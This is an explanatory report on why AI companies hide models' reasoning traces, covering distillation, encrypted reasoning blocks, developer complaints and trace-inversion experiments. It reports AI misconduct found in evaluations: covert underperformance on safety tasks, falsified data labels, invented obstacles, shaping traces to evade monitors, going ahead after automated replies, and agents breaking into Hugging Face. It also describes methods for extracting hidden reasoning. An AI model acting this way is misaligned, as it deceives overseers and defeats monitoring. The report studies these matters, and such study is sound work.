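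At least one provider has made an exception for selected customers. When Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025, it invited customers who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering to ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode". According to the current documentation, no display setting returns the raw trace. Some customers may still have access through the sales team, since such an arrangement would not necessarily appear as a setting.

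### The encrypted reasoning block

Hiding the trace causes a problem when a model works in several steps. Suppose a customer asks a model to order 60 pens. The model reasons that it needs 5 packs and that a discount applies above £10, then calls a tool to look up the current price and stops. The customer's software runs the tool and sends the price back in a new request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so it needs its earlier reasoning to continue. But the customer has never seen that reasoning and cannot supply it.

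The provider can store the trace on its own servers, or it can encrypt the trace and give it to the customer to send back. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that encryption saves the provider from having to store anything. OpenAI added this option in May 2025 for business customers who don't allow it to retain their data.

Anthropic's API sends each block of thinking with a signature that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, whether the readable part is a summary or empty. When the customer's software returns the block, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into the model's prompt. The server ignores any text the customer has added to an empty block. Google's thought signatures serve the same purpose, and since Gemini 3 its API has rejected some tool-use requests that omit them.

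The customer therefore holds a complete copy of the trace, which only the provider's system can read. But the customer chooses when to send it back and what to put around it, and in 2026 distillers and security researchers used this to make models print the reasoning inside.

Anthropic responded with restrictions, which it describes in *Preserved thinking*. The API now checks that a block comes back with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and earlier messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails by default. The developer can choose to have the block dropped instead, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

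On some of the newest models, a block also works only for the account that created it and linked accounts. Anthropic says this stops distillers from moving collected blocks to new accounts after a ban, and protects private information if someone leaks a conversation. The checks on earlier messages cause problems for ordinary developers, whose software often shortens or rewrites long conversations to save space. Anthropic acknowledges that such software may need changes and offers its own tools for the same purpose.

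### Developers that publish the full trace

DeepSeek published R1's weights as well as its traces. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read every token, so hiding the trace in DeepSeek's own API would have protected very little. The licence allows distillation, and DeepSeek has released several distilled versions, including the 7B model used as the teacher in the antidistillation experiments.

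The commercial incentives differ too. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from models that customers can't get elsewhere, and a good copy could take some of those customers away. A developer that releases its weights already accepts that others will run and adapt them, and a wide following may help it attract users and talent. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The Olmo models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models.

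OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of some models and made it available for others. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with their full reasoning available. It advised developers not to show this reasoning directly to their own users, because it could contain false or harmful content. Preventing distillation can't explain that advice, because the weights were already public.

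### How much of the concealment distillation explains

The gpt-oss advice suggests that OpenAI's worry about unsafe text in raw traces is genuine, but a company can address that worry without hiding every trace. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic encrypted only the flagged passages and left the rest readable. It gave up this method after three months, so it must also have had some other reason to hide traces. Zhang and colleagues mention another possible reason, that traces can reveal system prompts, safety policies or private information.

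Monitoring is a better reason for keeping the raw trace private. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often stated their intentions in the trace, sometimes thinking "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. It also found that strong training pressure on the trace can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. A company that shows customers every trace has a motive to apply that pressure so that the model doesn't embarrass it. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the trace, which lets the company avoid putting this pressure on the original.

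OpenAI still valued the raw trace, and said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But a company could avoid training on its traces and still publish them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so monitoring doesn't explain why a provider would encrypt the trace or refuse requests to reveal it.

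The threat of distillation explains why the companies hide and summarise reasoning, and in 2026 they began to say so. In February, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the large AI developers set up to work on safety, named the extraction of reasoning as one of the most urgent methods of distillation. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused rivals of seeking Claude's reasoning and said the company was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation. Anthropic's page on preserved thinking says that it encrypts thinking blocks to prevent distillation. In October, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers. OpenAI wrote in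 November that traces are especially valuable as training data because they can contain information the final answer leaves out.

These statements show why the companies guard their traces now. They are weaker evidence of why the companies first decided to do so, because the companies made the statements after detecting large campaigns and had an interest in describing their earlier choices as prudent. For o1, OpenAI very probably meant distillation when it cited competitive advantage, but competitive advantage was only one of the factors it listed. "Preventing misuse" in Anthropic's 2025 documentation could refer to distillation, to the jailbreaks Anthropic had warned about with Claude 3.7, or quite possibly to both.

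The evidence that hiding reasoning was meant to prevent distillation is weakest for Google. Google withdrew its models' raw thoughts less than four months after the s1 team showed how useful they were for distillation, but its announcement gave readability as the reason, and the timing could be a coincidence.

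## What hidden reasoning costs users, auditors and safety researchers

When Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio in May 2025, developers who had been reading the thoughts objected immediately. They listed what they had lost in *Massive Regression* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum started by the user Ji_LingXuan, whose opening post received 107 likes. The thread is good evidence of the kinds of loss, but not of how many customers were affected, because people who post in such threads are mostly annoyed.

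### What developers lost

Most of the complaints were about debugging. One developer explained that the thoughts began by breaking down the request, so a misunderstanding often showed up within a paragraph and the developer could reword the prompt to correct it. Another wrote that without the thoughts they discovered misunderstandings too late and used more tokens than before on repeated attempts to fix them.

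Suppose a developer's software quotes £15 for the 60 pens instead of £13.50. A raw trace might include the line "offers can't be combined, so no discount", and the developer would know which instruction to reword. If a summary included only that the model worked out the total and considered the discount, the developer would have to guess which instruction caused the error and test each guess.

Others used the thoughts to manage long conversations, keeping reasoning that moved the task forward and deleting failed attempts, which would distract the model. One user cancelled a subscription because they could no longer check that Gemini was following their standing instructions in every response. Some also found the thoughts more candid than the answers. The thoughts might mention a mistake by the user that the polite answer left out.

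Another objection was that customers who see only a summary can't count the reasoning tokens they are billed for, as they could with the full text, and have to accept Google's figure.

A Google employee first replied by asking developers how they used raw thoughts, which further annoyed several of them. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* attributes a longer reply to Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He accepted that some uses require raw thoughts and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He also defended the summaries as an improvement for API developers, since the API had returned no thoughts at all for some months. He added that the summaries did not affect how the model reasoned and that very few users of the consumer Gemini app read the thoughts. In the long run, he could imagine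 raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems". Other Google staff conceded in the thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging, and promised early notice of future changes.

Kilpatrick's point about the app is reasonable, but it doesn't address the concerns of the developers, who were a different group of customers. Google can't easily make an exception for them, because it seldom knows which customers are distillers. Kilpatrick did not mention distillation, though one developer in the thread had already guessed it was the real reason.

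By late 2026, customers were using models as agents that work for long periods with little supervision, which made hidden reasoning a bigger problem. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so without it a failing process runs longer before anyone notices. He gives no measured case of this. An agent's tool calls usually still pass through the customer's software, which can block a destructive call even without that early warning.

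### What a summary gives back

A summary suits some readers better than the full trace. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users cannot make sense of raw traces, and that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. He expects summaries to be easier to follow but doubts that they reflect how the model reached its answer. He compares them to the tidy solution a teacher presents to the class after many false starts on a new problem.

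The table compares the two forms of concealment for each use of the trace.

| Use of the full trace | With a summary | With no reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a misread request early | Often possible, if the summary mentions the misreading | Only from the next tool call or the answer |
| Finding the exact faulty step | Seldom possible, because summaries often omit the numbers and intermediate steps | Only if the answer shows its working |
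| Checking the number of billed tokens | Not possible | Not possible |
| Keeping a record of why the model acted | A paraphrase by another model | Prompts, tool calls and answers only |
| Explaining a result to an end user | Usually easier than with the full trace | Depends on the answer's own explanation |

The second row matters most to developers. The OpenAI summary that Zhang and colleagues print gives the right plan for a vector problem but none of the numbers, so a developer could not have used it to find an arithmetic error.

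Summaries are also unreliable as a product feature. A developer reported in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had suddenly stopped returning them for one type of request. Someone posting in the 2025 thread wrote that the thinking often disappeared altogether in Chinese conversations. Contributors to *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude* found some summaries too unpredictable to show to their own customers, including one with the phrase "I feel a bit overqualified".

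### Reading traces to catch misbehaviour

OpenAI hid o1's traces partly because it wanted to read them for signs of misbehaviour, a practice researchers call chain-of-thought monitoring. A second model usually does the reading because there is far too much text for people to review.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, tests how much access to the reasoning trace helps a monitor. After a model carried out a task, the monitor (GPT-5.6 Sol) answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint OpenAI had slipped into the task influenced its answer, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The monitor saw only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI's score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it correctly leaves alone, so a monitor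 can't do well by flagging everything. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and final answer.

Reasoning traces matter more for detecting misbehaviour that resembles an honest mistake than for detecting plainly destructive actions. OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many severe cases from actions alone. But when a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs badly on a test, its actions show a poor result that an incapable model would also produce.

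Providers that hide traces can still read them. OpenAI runs a monitor over the full traces and actions of all Astra traffic that uses tools, both inside the company and for outside customers. For internal use, the most urgent alerts page staff who can stop the work. This gives customers some protection, but OpenAI built the monitor to find misaligned behaviour such as deleting data without permission, so it doesn't replace a developer's own check that the model understood the task.

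### Evaluators with special access

Outside evaluators can read the traces if the provider lets them. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5's reasoning traces before the model's release. Some of those traces included correct statements that the model was being tested.

The Astra system card includes work by two outside organisations, and in both cases the traces changed how the results could be interpreted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could see its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because at one of the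 higher reasoning settings its reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Astra's actions alone would have suggested a great improvement. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared this figure with the older GPT-5.5's, which was 27.7%.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking tasks that it could not easily solve within the rules. Astra often asked for permission before doing something questionable, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The raw reasoning showed that it sometimes knew the replies were automated. An auditor with only a log of its actions could not tell whether it had mistaken the replies for consent.

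UK AISI, a public body with a formal testing arrangement, had much the same problem as the developer whose Gemini summaries had disappeared. It intends to monitor summarised reasoning during its cyber evaluations, but according to OpenAI's system card, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs.

Traces are useful after an incident too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, investigated the break-in. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

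Ordinary customers and most academic researchers cannot see hidden reasoning traces. They can monitor a closed model's actions, answers and any summaries the provider supplies, or they can study models with public traces, such as DeepSeek-R1. Findings from R1 may not hold for a closed model trained differently.

### Whether hiding a trace keeps it informative

Hiding traces can also help safety, because a company has no motive to make traces look good if users can't see them. Training traces to look good can teach a model to conceal its intentions, so traces without that training should remain a better record for monitors.

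The argument is plausible, but it depends on the company leaving the trace alone, and outsiders can't check that. OpenAI reports that it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the traces. Even so, the traces became much less useful to monitors. Astra wrote shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, left more of them empty or nearly empty, and more often omitted the evidence a monitor needs. Hiding the traces did not keep them informative, though they might have been even worse if OpenAI had trained them to please readers.

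The case against hiding traces is that the public then has to trust the provider's account of its own model. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that made it more capable but obscured its reasoning. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but gave no details and did not deny that OpenAI had used such a technique. TNW (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and that people on both sides of the argument had signed the same position paper in July 2025. In that paper, around forty researchers described the ability to monitor reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

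Customers could not settle the dispute by looking at traces themselves. In November, Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI researchers had studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and traced the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as to the models' greater ability. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Design choices therefore played some part, though this doesn't confirm The Information's account.

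OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unfavourable results itself and letting outsiders test the model. But it chose the testers, how long they had and which version they tested. UK AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

### How much the full trace would tell

How much is lost by hiding reasoning traces depends on how much information they contain. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether traces are faithful, meaning that they mention what influenced the answer, by giving models questions with hints and checking whether the reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users*. Both models are now old, but the problem persists. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, on health questions,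 inserting a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of it.

In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Across OpenAI's whole set of tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor, while those that saw only traces did worse. Some of the gain came from flaws in the tests or from Astra's clumsier attempts at concealment. Still, the gap between what the provider and the customer can see is probably smaller for Astra than for earlier models.

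A further worry is that a model could shape its trace to mislead a monitor. OpenAI tests this ability by telling a model to reason under some constraint, such as avoiding certain words. In March 2026, it looked negligible. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed it 0.3% of the time in traces of 10,000 characters, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported. Six months later, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the figures were:

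| Model | Traces that obeyed the constraint |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure is not directly comparable, because longer traces are harder to control, but the rise within the table is steep. UK AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Monitors have less to read when a model can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning.

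When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the traces caught it in fewer than 11% of cases, whereas it caught GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly 100%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long calculation inside unrelated text, so tasks that require written reasoning should remain easier to monitor. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

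These results reduce the value of traces to safety researchers more than to developers. A safety monitor needs the trace to reveal something the model may have reason to leave out, whereas a developer investigating why the discount disappeared needs only to find the wrong assumption somewhere in the working, which the model has no reason to conceal. Traces do become less useful to developers when they are shorter or harder to read. UK AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was still generally understandable, but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models.

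*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes a case from November 2026 in which full traces helped less than expected. OpenAI built matched programming tasks and presented them either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The article quotes Marcus Williams, who wrote that there was no evidence that this was strategic, and that the model might find the tasks dubious and not want to refuse openly. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers noticed it from the work itself, where a customer could have found the same evidence without seeing the trace.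 Astra had added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused.

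## What a student can learn when the trace is hidden

Hiding the reasoning trace takes useful information away from customers and auditors, so providers need good evidence that it makes distillation harder. Three sets of tests from 2026 provide relevant evidence. Researchers at Cornell Tech trained student models using only what a customer of a closed model can see. OpenAI and Anthropic trained students on their own models' output, so they could measure what the hidden traces add.

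### Writing reasoning to fit an answer

A model that hides its reasoning still returns an answer and often a summary, and explaining a known answer is easier than finding it. Someone who knows that the 60 pens cost £13.50, and that the working involved packs and a discount, can fill in the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech group that measured GPT-5.4 mini's summaries, trained a model to fill in missing reasoning in this way and called the method trace inversion. The synthetic trace only has to lead plausibly from the question to the answer, even if it differs from the teacher's real one.

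The inversion model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the output of a surrogate, an open reasoning model whose full traces anyone can read. Zhang and colleagues took the surrogate's traces for 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection covering mathematics, science, programming and logic, and shortened each trace into a summary in GPT-5.4 mini's style. The inversion model learned to reproduce the full trace from the question, answer and summary. A second version learned to do so from the question and answer alone. The teacher answered a separate set of 10,000 questions, and the inversion model wrote a trace for each.

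They tried two surrogates, DeepSeek-R1 and a much weaker model with 1.5 billion weights that was distilled from R1. The weaker one is the more realistic test, because a distiller usually wants to copy a teacher that is better than any model already available.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of each on:

- the teacher's answers, which often include some working;
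- its summaries and answers;
- the surrogate's own traces and answers, which need no access to the teacher;
- the synthetic traces with the teacher's answers;
- the teacher's real traces, which was possible only when the teacher was R1.

### Results with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher

The table gives each student's accuracy on MATH-500 and on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

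| Training data | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Synthetic traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
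| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Synthetic traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize two comparisons most. Llama scored 52.4% on MATH-500 after training on synthetic traces, but 16.4% after training on summaries and answers. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on synthetic traces, but 19.7% after training on the weak surrogate's own traces.

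Both gains are smaller when measured against the untrained student. Llama started at 42.1%, so the synthetic traces added about 10 points, not 36. The distiller must also have already had R1's traces, because the inversion model was trained on them. Training Llama directly on those traces gave 59.6%, so this distiller would have done better to ignore GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen started at 28.3% on JEEBench and gained about 3 points, which left it slightly below the weak surrogate (32.6%) and far below GPT-5.4 mini (85.1%).

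The result still supports part of the paper's claim. With the weak surrogate, Qwen scored 10 to 12 points higher on these two benchmarks with synthetic traces than with the surrogate's own, so the closed model's answers and summaries helped. Llama improved only on JEEBench. When the surrogate was R1, which is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, the synthetic traces were not reliably better than R1's own. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the teacher is much better than the best surrogate.

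These scores also vary within the paper. Llama scores 52.4% on MATH-500 and 19.9% on JEEBench in one place, but 50.2% and 15.5% in a later comparison that seems to use the same setup. The lower JEEBench score is below the untrained student's, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Why training on answers made students worse

In a parallel experiment with R1 as the teacher, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after it trained on R1's answers. Zhang and colleagues think that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this kind of problem, so further training could disturb what it had learned. With the weak surrogate, Qwen scored 71.8% after training on synthetic traces. This was nearly 11 points higher than after training on answers, but only 0.6 points, or three questions in 500, above its accuracy before the experiment.

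On this benchmark, the synthetic traces beat the answers and summaries mostly by not lowering Qwen's score, which was almost as high without distillation. JEEBench is a better test for Qwen because it left more room to improve, and Qwen's score there rose from 28.3% to 36.3% in the same experiment.

Some of the damage from answers and summaries probably has little to do with reasoning. Qwen solved 28.9% of the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench before training, 0.8% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and none after training on that model's summaries and answers. Qwen is unlikely to have forgotten how to program after 10,000 examples. More likely, it learned to respond too briefly or in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The summaries also had inconsistent effects. Adding them to GPT-5.4 mini's answers cut Qwen's MATH-500 score from 68.4% to 19.8%, but adding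 summaries of R1's traces, written to resemble OpenAI's, raised it from 61.0% to 63.0%.

If format explains much of the damage, the 16.4% for Llama overstates how well trace inversion works. It also overstates how much protection hiding the trace gives, since a competent distiller would notice the format problem and fix it.

### What R1's real traces were worth

The experiment with R1 as the teacher gives the best estimate of how much hiding the trace hinders distillation, because Zhang and colleagues could also train students on the real traces. The synthetic traces in this table come from the weak surrogate.

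| Student and benchmark | No training | Synthetic traces, no summary | Synthetic traces, with summary | R1's real traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3% | 29.7% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 42.1% | 44.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6% | 16.3% | 24.2% | 23.8% |

We can learn little from the first row, because even the real traces barely helped Qwen. In the second, the real traces added 15.4 points and the synthetic ones 8.0, so hiding the trace removed about half of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's 36.3% with synthetic traces as matching its 43.7% with real ones, which overstates how close the scores are. Hiding the trace also removed about half of the benefit in the third row, but none in the fourth.

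Withholding the summary as well removed most of the attack's gain over the untrained student. Qwen gained 1.4 points on JEEBench, Llama gained 2.7 on MATH-500, and Llama's score on JEEBench didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inversion still works without summaries, and it did beat training on answers in most of these comparisons.

A stronger surrogate seems to make up for a missing summary. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and R1 as the surrogate, removing the summary lowered students' scores by only 2 to 5 points on MATH-500 and JEEBench. The experiment with R1 as the teacher may also overstate how much a real provider's summary helps. R1 doesn't supply summaries, so the researchers had to make them, presumably with the same summariser that had prepared the inversion model's training data. A provider's summaries would fit the inversion model less well.

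### How close the synthetic traces came

R1's real traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. When given a summary, the inversion model trained on the weak surrogate wrote about 5,000 tokens. Its traces scored 53% for word overlap with the real ones, on a measure that combines how much of each text appears in the other. Qwen, asked to write out the missing reasoning without first being trained to do so, wrote about 1,000 tokens and scored 35%.

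Word overlap is a weak test because any two solutions to the same problem share its numbers and vocabulary. That is why even the untrained attempt reached 35%. Zhang and colleagues treat overlap as secondary and judge the traces by what students learn from them.

In a few cases, students learned slightly more from synthetic traces than from real ones. With R1 as both teacher and surrogate, and without summaries, Qwen scored 74.1% on MATH-500 with synthetic traces and 72.2% with real ones, a difference of only about ten questions out of 500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inversion model, which is given the answer, writes clean reasoning without R1's dead ends. The traces they print don't fit this very well. One, on dividing a platoon of soldiers into brigades, has several "wait" moments, a wrong subtraction and repeated checks of an answer already reached.

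### More data, and the limits on programming

The most worrying result for providers is that the student improved as the number of requests grew. With R1 as the surrogate and GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 67.0% with 5,000 requests to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000, almost 10 points above its untrained score. Accuracy on JEEBench rose from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 44.5%, so the gain there was flattening.

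Ten thousand requests cost $173.28. At that rate, the 114,000 questions in OpenThoughts would cost about $2,000. The cost therefore wouldn't stop a distiller, though Zhang and colleagues did not go beyond 25,000 requests.

The results for programming were worse. Llama solved 13.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems before training and between 8.6% and 10.2% after training on synthetic traces. Training on R1's real traces also left it at about 10%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that was too mathematical in style and to differences in format. When they kept only the answers for programming questions, Llama's score on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%. This fits Jiang's result on short Python programs.

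Trace inversion doesn't use the teacher's own trace, so defences that spoil the trace but preserve the answer, such as PART or trace rewriting, should have no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal study in the same post as its new defences against trace extraction. The study measured how much a teacher's exact reasoning adds to what customers can already see. Two students began as the same pretrained model and learned from a teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One learned from the exact reasoning traces. The other learned from what users normally see, including final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, such as the commands a model runs and the results it gets back.

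After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, after which the result depended on the inference budget, the amount of computing a student may use on a task. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with exact traces led only at the largest budget tested, while the student trained on visible material led at smaller budgets.

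Other accounts make the advantage look more secure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* refers to "higher inference budgets", which suggests more than one budget, and O’Shei leaves out the condition.

One possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough compute to finish. If so, the largest budget may be the one that matters for security. An attacker looking for a single serious flaw in a valuable system can afford to run a model for a long time, whereas someone running thousands of routine tasks can't. But a lead at one end of the tested range is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether the lead would grow or disappear at larger budgets. In separate experiments, Javaheri and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning removed much of the effect of distillation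 defences.

The study measures what exact traces add, not how much skill a student gains from the visible material. That gain could be large. In security work, a record of every command and its result already shows much of the method, as a worked solution does in mathematics.

OpenAI concluded that protecting its reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. It ran the study itself, chose the models, benchmarks and budgets, and decided what to publish, in a post that defends its policy of keeping reasoning hidden. The press accounts also give only the order of the two students, not the size of the lead. But OpenAI reported a result that partly undermines its own case, when it could have stopped after the first round of training. The result deserves some weight, but not much until someone else repeats it.

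### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic tested its own defences for its August 2026 risk report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. A security blogger summarises the tests in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student really improves on agentic tests of programming, offensive cyber or biology. The first condition is easy to meet. The Cornell Tech group, for example, collected that many responses from GPT-5.4 mini for $173.

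The report covers two defences. The first is the familiar summary of the reasoning trace. The second paraphrases connector text, the remarks a model writes between tool calls, such as why it will open one file before another. These remarks can contain a good deal of reasoning, and customers see them even when the trace is hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, replaces each passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic presumably leaves longer passages alone because they are more likely to be something the customer asked for, such as a report.

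Anthropic measured the effect of the defences by fine-tuning base models (models not yet trained as assistants) on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced how much these student models improved on programming and cyber tasks. The biology results were mixed. This may be because biology tasks depend more on facts, which survive in an answer or a summary, but nothing in the blogger's account confirms this.

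This is the only one of the three tests that used a provider's real traffic and summaries, so it is the most relevant to deployed products. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the blog gives no scores. "Clearly" could mean that the students learned almost nothing or that they learned somewhat less. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. According to ai.rud.is, they protected only Claude Fable 5 at the time. This must refer to the combination, since Anthropic has summarised reasoning by default since Claude 4. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing in one product for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

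The paraphrasing also hurts honest customers. Developers often read connector text to follow what an agent is doing, especially when they can't see the trace, and a paraphrase may drop a detail that would have shown them a mistake.

### Answers, summaries and traces as training data

A bare answer in mathematics or science is poor training data for a small student. In the Cornell Tech tests, both students scored lower on all three benchmarks after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers than before, even allowing for formatting problems. Answers are much more useful when they contain the procedure, as programs and records of tool calls do. That may be why OpenAI's student did so well without the exact traces, and why Anthropic extended its defences to connector text. Hiding the trace should protect a coding agent less than it protects a model that mainly answers questions, because the provider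 has to show the customer the agent's code and commands.

A student that copies GPT-5.4 mini's summaries learns to write a few headings and a plan without the steps. An inversion model can make better use of the summaries, because the headings help it decide which steps to write. With a weak surrogate, the summary provided most of the gain. This suggests that withholding summaries would protect a provider more than making them slightly vaguer, but at present any customer of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can ask for them.

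Full traces are usually the best training data of the three, but how much better they are depends on the distiller. A distiller with only a weak open model and no way to train it further loses the most when a provider hides the trace, perhaps half of the benefit or more. One with a strong open reasoning model can get good traces from that model for free. Llama, for example, reached 59.6% with traces from R1. Reinforcement learning also narrows the gap, at least at ordinary budgets. Providers worry most about well-funded developers with good models of their own, and hiding the trace probably hinders those developers least.

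## Tests in which the student gets further training after distillation

Almost every experiment so far measured the student right after it finished training on the teacher's text. A rival developer would normally train the student further, usually with reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues, at Oxford and Tübingen, argued that tests that stop early can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They pointed out that Anthropic's tests of its own defences, in its August risk report, also stopped after distillation.

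### Why a rival would keep training

Developers who describe their methods tend to use both distillation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 in three cycles, each consisting of distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and the model from each cycle generated the training data for the next. A distiller could substitute a competitor's traces for some of that data. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek put distillation last for DeepSeek-V4. It trained a separate expert model for each subject with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and distilled the experts into one model.

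To find out what each stage contributes, Javaheri and colleagues trained copies of several small models on a teacher's solutions, by reinforcement learning on the same questions, or on the solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, except for the smallest student, which learned from a 1.5B model. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

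| Student | No training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
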